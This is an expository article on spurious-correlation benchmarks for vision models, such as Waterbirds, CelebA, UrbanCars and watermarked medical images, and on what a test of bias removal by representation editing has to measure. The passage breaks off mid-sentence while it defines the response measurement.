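# Spurious-correlation benchmarks for vision models, and whether editing representations removes learned biases

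## How an image classifier comes to rely on a spurious cue

An image classifier is a program, now almost always a neural network, that sorts photographs into a fixed set of classes. Engineers train it by feeding it thousands of labelled photographs and adjusting its internal weights until its answers match the labels. This procedure doesn't specify which properties of a photograph the classifier should use. If most of the ducks in the training data sit on water, the water predicts the label "duck" almost as well as the duck's appearance does, so the trained classifier may rely on the water and misclassify a duck in a meadow.

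The water is a *spurious cue*, an image property that predicts the label in the training data but does not define the class. The duck's shape is a *core feature*, a property that does define the class. Researchers measure reliance on spurious cues with benchmark datasets in which they know the cue and how often it agrees with the label. Some also try to repair the classifier by *representation editing*, which means changing a network's internal activations, or the components that contribute to them, to remove a concept without retraining the network from scratch.

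### Waterbirds and its four groups

The standard example is Waterbirds, a dataset that Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues introduced in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019). They started with an existing collection of bird photographs that had species labels and a pixel mask for every bird. They labeled seabirds and waterfowl, such as albatrosses, gulls and mallards, "waterbird" and every other species "landbird". They then used the masks to cut out each bird and pasted it onto either a water background (ocean or lake) or a land background (bamboo or broadleaf forest). In the training set, 95% of waterbirds appear on water and 95% of landbirds appear on land. The validation and test sets split each class evenly between the two backgrounds.

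Here the background is the spurious cue and the bird itself is the core feature. A *group* is the set of all images that share one class label and one value of the cue, so two kinds of bird and two kinds of background make four groups. Zaigrajew, Baniecki and colleagues (2026), in *SwordBench*, a benchmark for edits to image representations, list the counts:

| Group | Training | Validation | Test | A classifier that sees only the background |
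|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land (majority) | 3,498 | 467 | 2,255 | all correct |
| Landbird on water (minority) | 184 | 466 | 2,255 | all wrong |
| Waterbird on land (minority) | 56 | 133 | 642 | all wrong |
| Waterbird on water (majority) | 1,057 | 133 | 642 | all correct |

The cue appears with its usual label in the *majority groups* and with a different label in the *minority groups*. The two minority groups together contain 240 of the 4,795 training images.

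A classifier that ignores the bird and predicts "waterbird" whenever the background is water, and "landbird" otherwise, gets 3,498 + 1,057 = 4,555 training images right (95.0%). On the test set, it gets 2,255 + 642 = 2,897 of 5,794 images right (50%). Its *worst-group accuracy*, its lowest accuracy on any group, is 0% because it misclassifies every landbird on water and every waterbird on land. Its *average group accuracy*, the unweighted mean over the four groups, is (100 + 0 + 0 + 100) / 4 = 50%.

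Plain accuracy can be misleading even on the balanced test set. Landbirds outnumber waterbirds by about 3.5 to 1, so a program that labels every image "landbird" scores 77.8%, far above the background classifier. Yet both have a worst-group accuracy of 0% and an average group accuracy of 50%.

### Why ordinary training finds the background

Ordinary training looks for the weights $\theta$ that minimise the average loss over the $n$ training images,

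$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i),$$

where the loss $\ell$ measures how badly the network's answer for image $x_i$ misses the label $y_i$. The technical name is empirical risk minimisation. Every image counts the same, so the 56 waterbirds on land carry 1.2% of the weight.

Given the group counts, a classifier that uses only the class frequencies cannot get its cross-entropy loss below about 0.54. One that also uses the background, and predicts the best possible probabilities for each one, reaches about 0.17. The background can therefore remove more than two thirds of this loss before the network has extracted anything about birds. Without the 240 exceptions to the background rule, the background alone could reduce the loss to zero.

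A network can deal with those exceptions in two ways. It can learn what distinguishes a waterbird from a landbird, which also helps with new photographs, or it can memorise the exceptions one by one, which does not. Large networks have ample capacity for memorising. Sagawa and colleagues trained a ResNet50, a widely used image network, for 300 passes over the data and got 100% training accuracy on every group. On the test set the same network scored 97.3% on average and 60.0% on its worst group. (Their average weights each group by its share of the training set. On that scale the pure background classifier would score 95.0%, so a headline figure of 97.3% is less impressive than it sounds.)

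Two variations of the experiment separate the stages. After a single pass over the data, the network scored 93.8% on average and 6.7% on its worst group, nearly the same as a classifier that uses only the background. In the other variation, a heavy penalty on large weights kept the network from fitting every training image. Accuracy fell to 35.7% on the worst training group and 21.3% on the worst test group, while the test average stayed at 95.7%. When the network cannot fit every image, ordinary training leaves the errors concentrated in the small groups. The worst-group test accuracy of 60.0% after full training means that the network had learned something about birds, since the background alone would not have helped it on that group. But the 40-point drop from training to test is what one would expect if it had memorised many of the exceptions.

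The exact figure depends on the training recipe. *SAGE* (Luo, Zhao and Liu, 2026), a paper on repairing such classifiers with generated images, reports that an ordinarily trained baseline reached 73.2% accuracy on the worst group of Waterbirds and 90.8% on average. The worst-group accuracy is higher than in 2019 but still more than 17 points below the average.

### Simplicity bias

Average loss explains why relying on the background is a good solution for the network, but not why the network learns it first, since the bird's shape predicts the label even better. The usual explanation is *simplicity bias*, the tendency of networks trained by gradient descent to fit simple functions of the input before complicated ones, and sometimes instead of them. This bias is usually helpful. *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity* (2022) describes a family of theories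 in which it is what keeps large networks from overfitting. The bias becomes harmful when the simplest predictor in the data is spurious.

In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020), Shah and colleagues showed that networks can rely entirely on a simple feature and ignore harder ones they are able to learn. One of their datasets joins two pictures into one image, pairing a handwritten 0 with a car for the first class and a handwritten 1 with a truck for the second. Either half is enough to get every label right. As *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) recounts, they trained a variety of networks on it and tried larger sizes, regularisation, adversarial training and ensembles. In every case the predictions depended entirely on the digit, and swapping the vehicle did not change them. On synthetic data with one simple feature and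 249 complex ones, each enough to predict the label, networks used only the simple one. When Shah and colleagues deleted the simple feature, the same kind of network learned the complex features and reached 100% accuracy.

It is less certain how far this applies to photographs, because the simple feature in those experiments was never wrong, whereas the background in Waterbirds is wrong 5% of the time. *Hierarchical Simplicity Bias of Neural Networks* (2023) reports that complex features can keep their predictive power when simple features predict the label only for some subgroups. Even for the digit-and-vehicle data, the 2026 work on diverse feature learning reports a way to find networks that use the vehicle, which is to treat the leading components of a network's weights as its most important features.

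On Waterbirds itself there is direct evidence about the order of learning. Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, took the largest group, landbirds on land, and every few epochs showed a ResNet50 in training the full images, the birds alone and the backgrounds alone. The network's outputs for the backgrounds settled much faster than its outputs for the birds. They also derived a condition for when this should happen. Write $\beta^s$ for the strength of the spurious cue, $\beta^c$ for the strength of the core feature and $\alpha$ for the share of majority images. If

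$$\beta^s(2\alpha - 1) > \beta^c,$$

then for some initial stretch of training the network leans, on average, towards the right answer on majority images and towards the wrong answer on minority images, where it does worse than a coin toss. With $\alpha = 0.95$ the factor $2\alpha - 1$ is 0.9, so the cue has to be only about 11% stronger than the core feature. The proof covers an idealised data model and an approximation in which a very wide network behaves almost linearly in its weights, and "strength" stays an abstract quantity that nobody has measured for real birds.

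LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, dropped that approximation and analysed a small two-layer network trained in the ordinary way. Their inputs are strings of plus and minus ones. The true label depends on whether the first two entries differ, so neither entry is useful alone, while the third entry equals the label in the majority of examples. The network learns to use the third entry exponentially fast. It then classifies the majority examples correctly and by a wide margin, so they produce little further error to learn from, and progress on the true rule stalls. Given enough data to learn the true rule if the cue were absent, accuracy tends to 1 on the majority and to 0 on the minority as the inputs get longer.

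That theorem requires the minority share to shrink towards zero. For a fixed share, as in Waterbirds, the two researchers have only preliminary evidence, but it is more encouraging. It suggests that the network eventually also learns the true rule while retaining the cue, with separate sets of neurons for the two.

More data can also change which feature a network learns. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) treats learning as a trade-off between the length of a rule's description and the length of the description of the labels it gets wrong. A complex feature shortens the total only once the simple one has enough exceptions. On a partly synthetic benchmark, networks switched features in the order that this account predicts. The 240 exceptions in Waterbirds may be too few to cause a switch. More data would not always help on this account,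 because it can also lead networks to learn cues that are both complex and unreliable.

### Why the fault stays hidden

Developers normally check a classifier on a validation set, images held back from training. They usually create this set by splitting the available data at random, so it has the same correlation as the training set. The background classifier would score about 95% on such a split of Waterbirds. *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues, 2026) gives this as the reason shortcuts can go unnoticed until the classifier is used on images where the correlation no longer holds.

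Computing worst-group accuracy helps only somewhat in checking whether a classifier relies on the background, because the smallest group may have too few images for a reliable estimate. A random validation set of 1,199 images would contain about 14 waterbirds on land, so a single photograph would change that group's accuracy by about seven percentage points. The actual Waterbirds validation set has 133 because Sagawa and colleagues made the images by pasting birds onto backgrounds and could choose how many waterbirds to place on land. They warn that tuning on a skewed validation set would be harder and noisier.

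A classifier that scores well by relying on a spurious cue is often called a "Clever Hans" predictor. The name comes from a horse that appeared to do arithmetic at exhibitions in Germany in the early twentieth century, tapping out the answers with a hoof. In 1907 the psychologist Oskar Pfungst showed that the horse was reacting to the questioner's involuntary movements. It got 50 of 56 questions right when it could see the questioner and 2 of 35 when it could not.

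*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) describes a network for detecting pneumonia on chest X-rays, a case that goes back to Zech and colleagues (2018). The network relied on markers in the images that differed between hospitals. Pneumonia was more common at some hospitals than at others, so the markers predicted the diagnosis without any information from the lungs. Testing on held-out X-rays from the same hospitals would not have exposed this, since the markers predict the diagnosis there too.

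### Where the cue sits inside the network

A network processes an image in layers. Each layer computes a list of numbers, or vector of activations, called the layer's *representation* of the image. For a photograph in Waterbirds, the last representation before the answer must contain whatever information the network uses to answer, such as plumage, bill or waves. The final step is typically a *linear classifier*, which multiplies each number in the representation $h$ by a fixed weight, adds the results and a constant $b$, and answers "waterbird" if the total $w^\top h + b$ is positive and "landbird" if it is negative. One can train a second linear classifier on the same representation to answer "water" or "land" instead. If it succeeds, the representation contains information about the background that a weighted sum can extract.

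Representations of Waterbirds images probably contain both the bird and the background. Fazla and Hashemi looked for pairs of images with similar representations in a ResNet50 trained on Waterbirds and in CLIP, a large model pretrained on captioned images. In both models, they found pairs with the same background but birds that looked quite different. Luo and colleagues build on the observation that a network can still encode core features, such as the bird, when its final classifier relies heavily on the spurious cue, which is why retraining only the last layer can help.

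The two may be separable. Vitry and colleagues decomposed the activations of a ResNet-18 trained on Waterbirds into ten components per class and reliably found one that responded almost entirely to background. Suppressing the components their method ranked most suspect raised worst-group accuracy by up to 17.9 points without changing the network's weights.

In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) found that models trained on Waterbirds depend on only a low-dimensional projection of their inputs. If bird and background have to share a few dimensions, removing one from the representation may well damage the other. Zaigrajew and colleagues use *collateral damage* to mean the accuracy an edit loses on images without the cue, and an edit that raises worst-group accuracy can still cause a lot of it. The question for every method of representation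 editing is therefore whether it can remove a cue that the network encodes in its representation while the rest keeps working.

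## How the benchmark datasets are built

To tell whether an edit removes a cue and leaves the rest of the network working, researchers need to know what the cue is and how often it agrees with the label. Ideally, they also have a copy of each image without the cue. Waterbirds has no such copies, since every bird stands in front of some background. Other benchmarks have other limitations, which depend mostly on how the cue got into the images.

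### Painted and composed cues

Colored MNIST consists of handwritten digits coloured red or green. The classifier has to separate the digits 0 to 4 from the digits 5 to 9, and the colour usually agrees with the label. Few other benchmarks let researchers vary the strength of this correlation so freely. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) uses versions in which the colour matches the label in 80%, 90%, 95% or 99% of 30,000 training images. The rarest combination of label and colour has 3,002 images in the 80% version and 138 in the 99% version. Another version leaves out one combination entirely.

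The dataset's designers deliberately mislabel a quarter of the images, so a classifier that identifies every digit correctly matches the label only 75% of the time. In training, the colour matches the label at least 80% of the time. Colour is therefore the better predictor, and a network can prefer it without any bias towards simple features. (In Waterbirds, the bird is the better predictor.) In the test set, the colour matches the label only 10% of the time, so a classifier that uses only colour scores about 10%. At the mildest training correlation, Park and colleagues' ordinarily trained baseline reached 38.2% on average and 30.9% on its worst group. Their method reached 73.6% on the worst group, which is close to the 75% ceiling and so not directly comparable with scores of 90% on other datasets.

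Each UrbanCars image contains two cues, the background scene and an added object. Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026) describe the dataset's construction in *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*. The designers paste a car onto a city or countryside scene and add an object typical of one of the two, such as a traffic light or a cow. The classifier must label the car as an urban type, such as a sedan, or a country type, such as a pickup. Two types each of car, scene and object make eight groups. The hardest cases are cars whose scene and object both suggest the wrong class.

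*Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) reports that an ordinarily trained ResNet-50 was 98.5% accurate on images with the same mix of groups as the training data. Accuracy was 8.3 points lower when only the scene conflicted with the label and 10.1 points lower when only the object did. When both conflicted, it was 61.4 points lower, compared with the about 18 points expected if the two effects simply added up.

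A toy calculation shows how this can happen, and why removing one cue can increase a network's dependence on the other. Suppose the network adds up three pieces of evidence,

$$z = 3s + 3o + 2c,$$

where $s$ stands for the scene, $o$ for the object and $c$ for the car itself. Each is $+1$ if it points to the right class and $-1$ if it points to the wrong one, and the network answers correctly when $z$ is positive. The car always points to the right class, so $c = 1$. Now delete the scene term and change nothing else:

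| Image | Score with all three terms | Score without the scene |
|---|---|---|
| Scene and object both agree with the label | 8 (right) | 5 (right) |
| Only the scene misleads | 2 (right) | 5 (right) |
| Only the object misleads | 2 (right) | −1 (wrong) |
| Both mislead | −4 (wrong) | −1 (wrong) |

The network classified cars with a misleading object correctly only because the scene outweighed the object. Once the scene is gone, the object determines the network's answer in those cases, even though its weight is still 3. Further training can make this worse, because the network makes larger errors on the training images without the scene, and putting more weight on the object is an easy way to reduce them.

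Sebra, one of the corrections in the same comparison, reduced the loss from a conflicting scene from 8.3 points to 3.8 and increased the loss from a conflicting object from 10.1 to 14.8. This matches the expected trade-off, but the 14.8 figure varied by 8 points either way across three training runs, so the increase could be noise. Two other methods reduced both losses, so the trade-off is not inevitable. ShortcutProbe brought both down to about 3 points, and the paper's own method, run from a hand-made list, brought them to 0.5 and 2.1.

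These results are relevant to every benchmark with only one labelled cue. An edit that removes background information from a Waterbirds classifier could make the classifier rely more on an unlabelled cue. This would show up in the four group accuracies only if that cue varied between the groups.

Composition lets the designers change the scene, the object and the car separately. They can swap the scene behind a given car and count how often the network's answer changes. In *Peel, Don't Whack*, the ordinary network's answer changed 22.9% of the time. However, the lighting on the car may not match the scene, and the cut-out edges may make the car easier for a network to separate from its surroundings than it would be in a real street photograph.

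### Cues selected from annotated photographs

Designers can select real photographs instead of pasting images together. CelebA contains 202,599 photographs of celebrities, each with 40 yes-or-no labels for attributes such as smiling or wearing a necktie. In the usual benchmark, a model predicts whether a person's hair is blond, and gender is the spurious cue. Blond men appear in 1,387 of the 162,770 training images (0.9%). In Park and colleagues' comparison, an ordinarily trained network has an average accuracy of 95.1% and a worst-group accuracy of 62.6%. As with Waterbirds, the baseline depends on the training recipe, and Luo and colleagues report a worst-group accuracy of 44.6% with theirs.

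Delzer and Bender note that a network has to infer gender from many simpler features, including beards, hairstyles, eyebrows, makeup and chin shape, so they expect gender to be harder for a network to exploit than a watermark. Gender is also harder to isolate, because some of those features, especially hairstyle, are in the same part of the image as the hair colour the network is supposed to classify.

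CelebA's labels are also unreliable. *Identifying Incorrect Annotations in Multi-Label Classification Data* (2022) describes an algorithm that ranks images by how likely their labels are to be wrong. Of the 100 CelebA images the algorithm ranked as most suspect, 67 had label errors. The paper estimates that 15% of the full dataset, or about 30,000 images, has such errors. A frequent error is a missing "No_Beard" tag on people without beards.

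*MAAD-Face* (2020), a paper on another collection of labelled faces, compared CelebA's labels with human judgements and found that 85% were correct. This percentage is similar to the previous study's, but the result is much worse because it counts individual labels rather than images. With 40 labels per face, a 15% error rate means about six wrong labels on an average photograph. Some of the difference may come from what each study counts as an error, since many of the attributes have no sharp boundary.

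Error rates in CelebA's labels vary widely between attributes, and between the "yes" and "no" labels for the same attribute. *Consistency and Accuracy of CelebA Attribute Values* (2022) compared the original labels with a consensus of new annotators. For baldness, 43.4% of the 500 "yes" labels checked were wrong, against 0.41% of the 972 "no" labels. The paper suggests an ambiguous definition of "bald" as one possible cause, though nobody knows how the original annotators worked.

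Errors like these matter most in small groups. The test split contains 180 blond men, so each photograph accounts for 0.56 percentage points of that group's accuracy. If 18 of them were not blond, a classifier that judged hair colour perfectly would score 90% on the group. Park and colleagues list seven correction methods with worst-group accuracies between 89.0% and 91.4%. If blond men are the worst group for all seven, the gap between the best and worst methods is about four photographs, and the ranking is weak evidence that one method is better than another.

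MetaShift is a smaller, milder test of the same kind, in which models must tell cats from dogs when most of the cats are indoors and most of the dogs outdoors. Park and colleagues' version has 2,276 training images, with 196 (8.6%) in the smallest group. Their ordinary baseline reached 82.6% accuracy on the worst group and 91.3% on average, a much smaller gap than on CelebA. However, scores reported for MetaShift don't always come from the same test. Deep Feature Reweighting, a correction that retrains only a network's last layer, has a worst-group accuracy of 85.4% in Park and colleagues' comparison and 72.8% in Luo and colleagues', most likely because the two used different selections of photographs.

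Selection keeps the photographs real and lets designers set the group sizes, but they can't control what else changes along with the cue. Compared with outdoor photographs, indoor ones usually have different lighting, a closer camera and more furniture. There is no matching outdoor photograph of the same cat in the same pose, so a network that does worse on outdoor cats may be responding to the setting or to the cats' smaller size in the frame.

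### Inserted artifacts

Adding a mark to an existing photograph solves this problem. Let $x$ be an image, $x'$ the same image with a watermark, and $f$ the network's score for some class. Then

$$f(x') - f(x)$$

is the effect of the watermark on that image. The two inputs differ in nothing else, so no other property of the photograph can explain the change. Comparing a group of watermarked photographs with a group of unmarked ones cannot establish this, because the two groups may differ in many ways.

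*Self-Supervision on Images and Text Reduces Reliance on Visual Shortcut Features* (2022) describes an early example that used chest X-rays with five diagnostic labels, each with its own symbol. The researchers left 10% of the training images unmarked, gave 81% the symbols of all their correct labels, and gave the remaining 9% the symbols of all their incorrect ones. They tested each label three ways: with its symbol on every positive image, with its symbol on every negative image, and with no symbols at all. A network that depends on the symbols should do very well on the first test and very badly on the second. It may also do badly on the unmarked X-rays, because it has learned little about the disease or because it treats a missing symbol as evidence of health.

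Those unmarked X-rays are *clean images*, meaning images that lack a cue other images contain. Researchers can use them to check whether an edit caused unintended damage. If a network's accuracy on clean images falls after the edit, the network must have lost something other than its response to the cue.

Researchers often insert artifacts into skin-lesion photographs because these images already contain some. Surgical pen marks, rulers, plasters and camera reflections all appear in ISIC 2019, a public dataset for skin-cancer detection. In *ICON decomposition*, Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026) added two artificial ones, a microscope lens and a timestamp. They put the lens only on melanomas and trained ten networks, varying the share of melanomas with the lens from 0% to 90%. The networks relied on the lens more as the share grew. The network trained at 0% is a useful control. It never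 saw the lens in training, so any method that reports a lens shortcut in it is wrong. The timestamp appeared in none of the training sets, so it served as the same kind of control in a test of the network trained at 40%.

Zaigrajew and colleagues also included a watermark test in SwordBench. They took ten classes from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and laid a class name over each picture in transparent text. During training, each image carried the name of its own class, which made the network sensitive to the text. They then tested the network on images with the wrong name, such as a tractor with the word "church" over it. To test the edits, they kept only the pairs of object and word in which the text greatly reduced accuracy. This selection is reasonable for testing a repair, but the results don't show how often watermarks mislead a network in general.

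Delzer and Bender used a cue that varies continuously. They put a watermark in the corner of every CelebA face, with an opacity from 0 (invisible) to 1 (solid), and tested networks on telling smiling faces from unsmiling ones. They counted a watermark as opaque above 0.5, which puts two almost identical faces with opacities of 0.49 and 0.51 in different groups. There is no reason to expect a network to treat 0.5 as a boundary, so an edit has to handle a range of watermark strengths, not just presence or absence.

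Delzer and Bender also made two versions of the correlation. In the symmetric version, 98% of one class has a faint watermark and 98% of the other has an opaque one, so a classifier that uses only the watermark gets 98% of the training images right. In the asymmetric version, one class is split evenly between faint and opaque watermarks, while 98% of the other has faint ones. An opaque watermark then almost guarantees the first class, but a faint one leaves the class quite uncertain, and the best classifier that uses only the watermark is right 74% of the time. Both training sets have only 800 images, with 8 in each minority group, and the validation sets have 2 in each minority group. Delzer and Bender chose these sizes to imitate medical projects, where data are scarce.

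Artifacts inserted into real photographs are less realistic than naturally occurring ones, partly because they usually look much the same every time. Real plasters come in different sizes and colours, cast shadows and hide part of the skin. A stamped-on watermark may therefore be easier for an edit to remove than a real plaster.

### Cues already present in real data

*Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues, 2026) uses an ISIC benchmark of skin-lesion images in which the cue is a real artifact, patches on the skin. It reports scores for all test images and for the patch-free ones separately. The score is the probability that a network ranks a randomly chosen malignant lesion above a randomly chosen benign one. Group DRO, a training method that puts extra weight on the groups with the largest errors, scores 0.933 on all images and 0.923 on those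 without patches.

The drop of 0.010 could mean that the network still uses the patches to recognise some benign lesions, or that the patch-free lesions are harder to classify. The benchmark has no unpatched photographs of the patients who wore a patch, so it cannot separate the two explanations. Scoring the same patch-free photographs before and after an edit can still show whether the edit reduces accuracy on clean images.

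Camelyon17 contains microscope images of tissue from several hospitals, none of them clean, and the task is to recognise breast-cancer metastases. Delzer and Bender took images from two hospitals, one with pinker slides and the other with more purple ones. They then selected images so that the hospital predicted the diagnosis as strongly as the watermark predicts the label in their face dataset, with 8 training images in each of the smallest groups. They set the strength of this correlation artificially, although the colour difference is real. They explain that a similar correlation could arise if one hospital mostly screened healthy people while the other treated cancer patients.

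Every slide has some colour, so neither pink nor purple means "no cue". Some editing methods need to know which images contain the cue and which don't, so Delzer and Bender had to assign those roles arbitrarily, as they did for gender. Researchers can still measure whether an edit hurts accuracy on pink or purple slides, but they can't measure whether it hurts accuracy on slides without the cue.

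They left one dataset as they found it. It contains 1,507 microscope images of ovarian follicles, which the classifier has to sort into primordial (dormant) and growing ones. The number of cell layers around the follicle defines the class, but size goes along with it:

| | Small | Large |
|---|---|---|
| Primordial | 776 | 155 |
| Growing | 117 | 459 |

A classifier that uses only size gets 1,235 images right, or 82%. With a tenth of the images held out for testing, the test set has about a dozen small growing follicles, so a single mistake lowers accuracy on that group by about 8 percentage points.

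Size also differs from the other cues because it is connected to the biology. Growing follicles get larger, so the correlation, unlike one with a watermark or a stain, will probably hold at other hospitals. Size is still a spurious cue in the sense used here because it does not define the class. But a network that stops using it may become less accurate on ordinary patients and more accurate on unusual ones.

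### Tests for vision-language models

The datasets so far assume that someone trains a classifier on images with a known correlation. Models such as CLIP instead learn from hundreds of millions of captioned pictures or more, and can classify an image without any training on the task, which is called *zero-shot classification*. The model computes one vector for the image and one for each of several descriptions, such as "a photo of a pickup car", and chooses the description whose vector is most similar to the image's. Nobody sets the correlations in the training data, and the model gets no training on the benchmark that might correct them.

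Sarridis and colleagues tested 194 publicly available models of this type on CelebA and UrbanCars, and measured their general ability on ImageNet. The models have 63 million to 3.6 billion parameters, and their 24 training datasets range from 13 million to 12.8 billion examples. The researchers described the cars by type (compact, sports and sedan versus truck, jeep and pickup) rather than as "urban" or "country", to avoid mentioning the cues in the descriptions.

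They then calculated Spearman correlations, which run from −1 to 1 and measure how far two rankings of the models agree:

| | ImageNet accuracy | CelebA worst-group accuracy | UrbanCars worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Size of training dataset | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.41 |
| ImageNet accuracy | – | 0.68 | 0.27 |

Larger models are clearly better on ImageNet, somewhat better on CelebA and no better on UrbanCars. Two models with nearly equal ImageNet accuracy, 83.1% and 83.0%, have worst-group accuracies of 86.4% and 31.2% on UrbanCars.

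Sarridis and colleagues made 26 comparisons between models that differed only in size. On average, the larger model scored 2.6 points higher than the smaller one on ImageNet, but its worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars was 4.2 points lower. The UrbanCars results varied widely between pairs, with the larger model doing better in 12 comparisons and worse in 13. This is good evidence that size doesn't reliably help, but weak evidence that it hurts.

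Their claim about data calls for similar caution. Models trained on one filtered dataset of about two billion examples averaged 78.7% on the worst group of UrbanCars, while models trained on an unfiltered dataset of similar size averaged 54.1%. The researchers attribute the whole gap to filtering, but the models also differed in other respects, and the makers of the filtered dataset had enriched it in a further step. When the researchers compared training datasets for seven sets of otherwise matched models, those trained on larger and more carefully filtered datasets again tended to do better. The direction of the effect therefore seems right, though its size is uncertain.

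A zero-shot model may also score low on UrbanCars because it is bad at telling a jeep from a compact car, rather than because of the scene or the object. *Concept Regions Matter*, by Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi, makes a similar objection to CounterAnimal, a benchmark of photographs of 45 kinds of animal. Its designers split the photographs into an easy and a hard set according to CLIP's accuracy, and intended the hard set to contain unusual backgrounds. A version of CLIP misclassified 32.1% of the easy set and 46.6% of the hard set. If backgrounds caused the difference, mistakes that come from looking at the background should be much more common in the hard set.

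To check whether the background caused the model's mistakes, Agarwal and colleagues divided each image into regions that the model represents similarly. They blocked the model's access to one region at a time and measured how much the similarity between image and description fell. If the regions that mattered most lay outside the animal, they counted the mistake as background-driven. These mistakes made up 6.2% of errors in the easy set and 7.3% in the hard set. Confusion between similar animals was far more common, accounting for 60.4% of errors across the benchmark. Using the same procedure on ordinary ImageNet photographs, they attributed 9.1% of errors to the background.

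These figures probably understate the role of backgrounds. Suppose CLIP recognises a jaguar partly by the forest around it. In a photograph without the forest, it has only the animal to rely on and predicts "cheetah". The procedure would count this as confusion between similar animals, although the missing background caused the error. It identifies which parts of an image support the wrong answer, but it cannot show what would have led the model to the right one.

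The researchers who built the COVAR dataset changed image backgrounds directly. They took 50 images from each of 33 ImageNet classes, including birds, reptiles and vehicles, and used an image-editing model to place each object in 20 settings, such as a beach or a kitchen, which produced 33,000 images. They then made 11 variants of each, with changes in scale, viewpoint, orientation, position, rotation and cropping, bringing the total to 396,000.

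On the 33,000 images with new backgrounds, the CLIP model's accuracy was 23.8 points lower on average than on the originals. Some classes lost almost nothing and others lost more than 50 points. The average drop is much larger than the share of background-driven errors would suggest, which fits the suspicion that this share was underestimated. But some of the drop may have occurred because the editing model altered the objects or produced pictures that look slightly wrong. A useful control would be to have the editing model redraw each object on its original background and measure how far accuracy falls.

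Models that answer questions about images can also use shortcuts unrelated to the image. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MedQA-MM*, examined 7,706 multiple-choice questions from six medical collections. On average, 13 configurations of openly available models answered 62.6% correctly with the image, 54.0% without it, and 29.7% from the answer options alone.

To identify particular cues, the researchers created paired versions of questions. In 306 questions, the correct option was noticeably longer or more specific than the others. Making the options similar in length and specificity, without changing the image or the correct answer, lowered accuracy by 6.6 points. The researchers also made 200 pairs of images with and without annotations, such as marks pointing to the answer.

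Finally, Wang and colleagues put together 1,000 questions with fewer shortcuts, on which models score 5.2% without the image. Guessing among five options would score about 20%. The models probably score lower because the researchers chose questions partly by how much they depend on the image, which favours questions that models get wrong without it. The tested shortcuts rarely work on these questions, but a new model could find others, and the researchers describe the set as "shortcut-mitigated, not shortcut-free".

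### The datasets compared

The last column of this table matters as much as the strength of the cue for testing an edit to a network's representation, because it determines whether researchers can measure how much the edit harms performance on images that never contained the cue.

| Dataset | Task | Cue | Strength of the correlation in training | Smallest training group | Do cue-free images exist? |
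|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | Digits 0–4 or 5–9 | Red or green | 80% to 99% agreement | 3,002 down to 138 of 30,000 | Only the uncoloured originals |
| UrbanCars | Urban or country car | Scene and second object | Both cues usually agree with the label | Cars for which both cues mislead | Not for the scene; designers could omit the object |
| CelebA, hair colour | Blond or not | Gender | 0.9% of images show blond men | 1,387 of 162,770 | No |
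| MetaShift | Cat or dog | Indoors or outdoors | 8.6% of images are in the smallest group | 196 of 2,276 | No |
| CelebA, smiling | Smiling or not | Opacity of a watermark | 98% agreement (symmetric version) | 8 of 800 | Yes, the original photographs |
| Marked chest X-rays | Five diagnostic labels | One symbol per label | 81% correct symbols, 9% incorrect, 10% none | Depends on the label | Yes |
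| ISIC 2019 with inserted lens | Type of skin lesion | Microscope lens | On 0% to 90% of melanomas | Empty: no other lesion has the lens | Yes |
| ImageNet with watermarks | Ten object classes | Class name as text | Each image carries its own class name | Empty: no mismatched text in training | Yes |
| Camelyon17, two hospitals | Healthy tissue or metastasis | Colour of the stain | 98% agreement (symmetric version) | 8 of 800 | No |
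| Follicles | Primordial or growing | Size | 82% agreement | 117 of 1,507, before splitting | No |
| COVAR | 33 ImageNet classes | Background | Not set: a test for pretrained models | No training set | No |

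## What a test of bias removal has to measure

When worst-group accuracy rises by ten points after an edit, the network may also have become worse on photographs without the spurious cue. It may still encode the cue and respond to it. The gain may have come from something other than the edit, such as extra training. Researchers need a separate measurement for each of these possibilities.

### Five measurements

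Let $h(x)$ be the representation of image $x$ at some layer and $g$ be all the layers after it, so the network's score for a class is $f(x) = g(h(x))$. An edit $E$ changes the representation before it reaches $g$, and the score becomes $f_E(x) = g(E(h(x)))$.

*Accuracy where the cue misleads* is the share of correct answers on images whose cue suggests the wrong class. In Waterbirds, these images make up the two minority groups. When the cue is an artifact, researchers can make such images themselves. Bareeva, Dreyer and colleagues (2024), in *Reactive Model Correction*, found that light reflections in a set of skin-lesion photographs were correlated with one type of benign lesion, so they added a reflection to every photograph in a test set. Worst-group accuracy usually measures the same thing, but a correction can change which group is worst, so it is safer to report accuracy for every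 group. When Delzer and Bender retrained the last layer of a network on synthetic images of squares, the worst group changed from one with 1% of the training images to another with 25%.

*Accuracy on clean images* has to be measured separately because most edits also change the representations of images that don't contain the cue. Researchers score the same clean images before and after the edit, preferably class by class. Bareeva and colleagues describe a network that recognises horses partly by the hurdles they jump over. Hurdles have stripes, so removing the hurdle direction could make the network worse at recognising zebras. Overall accuracy can hide this kind of loss, because if accuracy on one of 1,000 equally common classes falls from 90% to zero, overall accuracy falls by only 0.09 percentage points.

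*Readability* is how well a new linear classifier can predict the cue from the edited representation $E(h(x))$. Researchers train it on some images and score it on others. It has to be new, because one trained before the edit may fail only because the information has moved. They then compare its accuracy with that of always guessing the more common value. In Delzer and Bender's asymmetric face dataset, 74% of training images have a faint watermark, so an accuracy of 75% would mean almost nothing. (A more complex classifier may still find information that a linear one misses.)

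*Response* is how much the output changes when only the cue changes. With $n$ pairs of an image $x_i$ and a marked copy $x_i'$, it is

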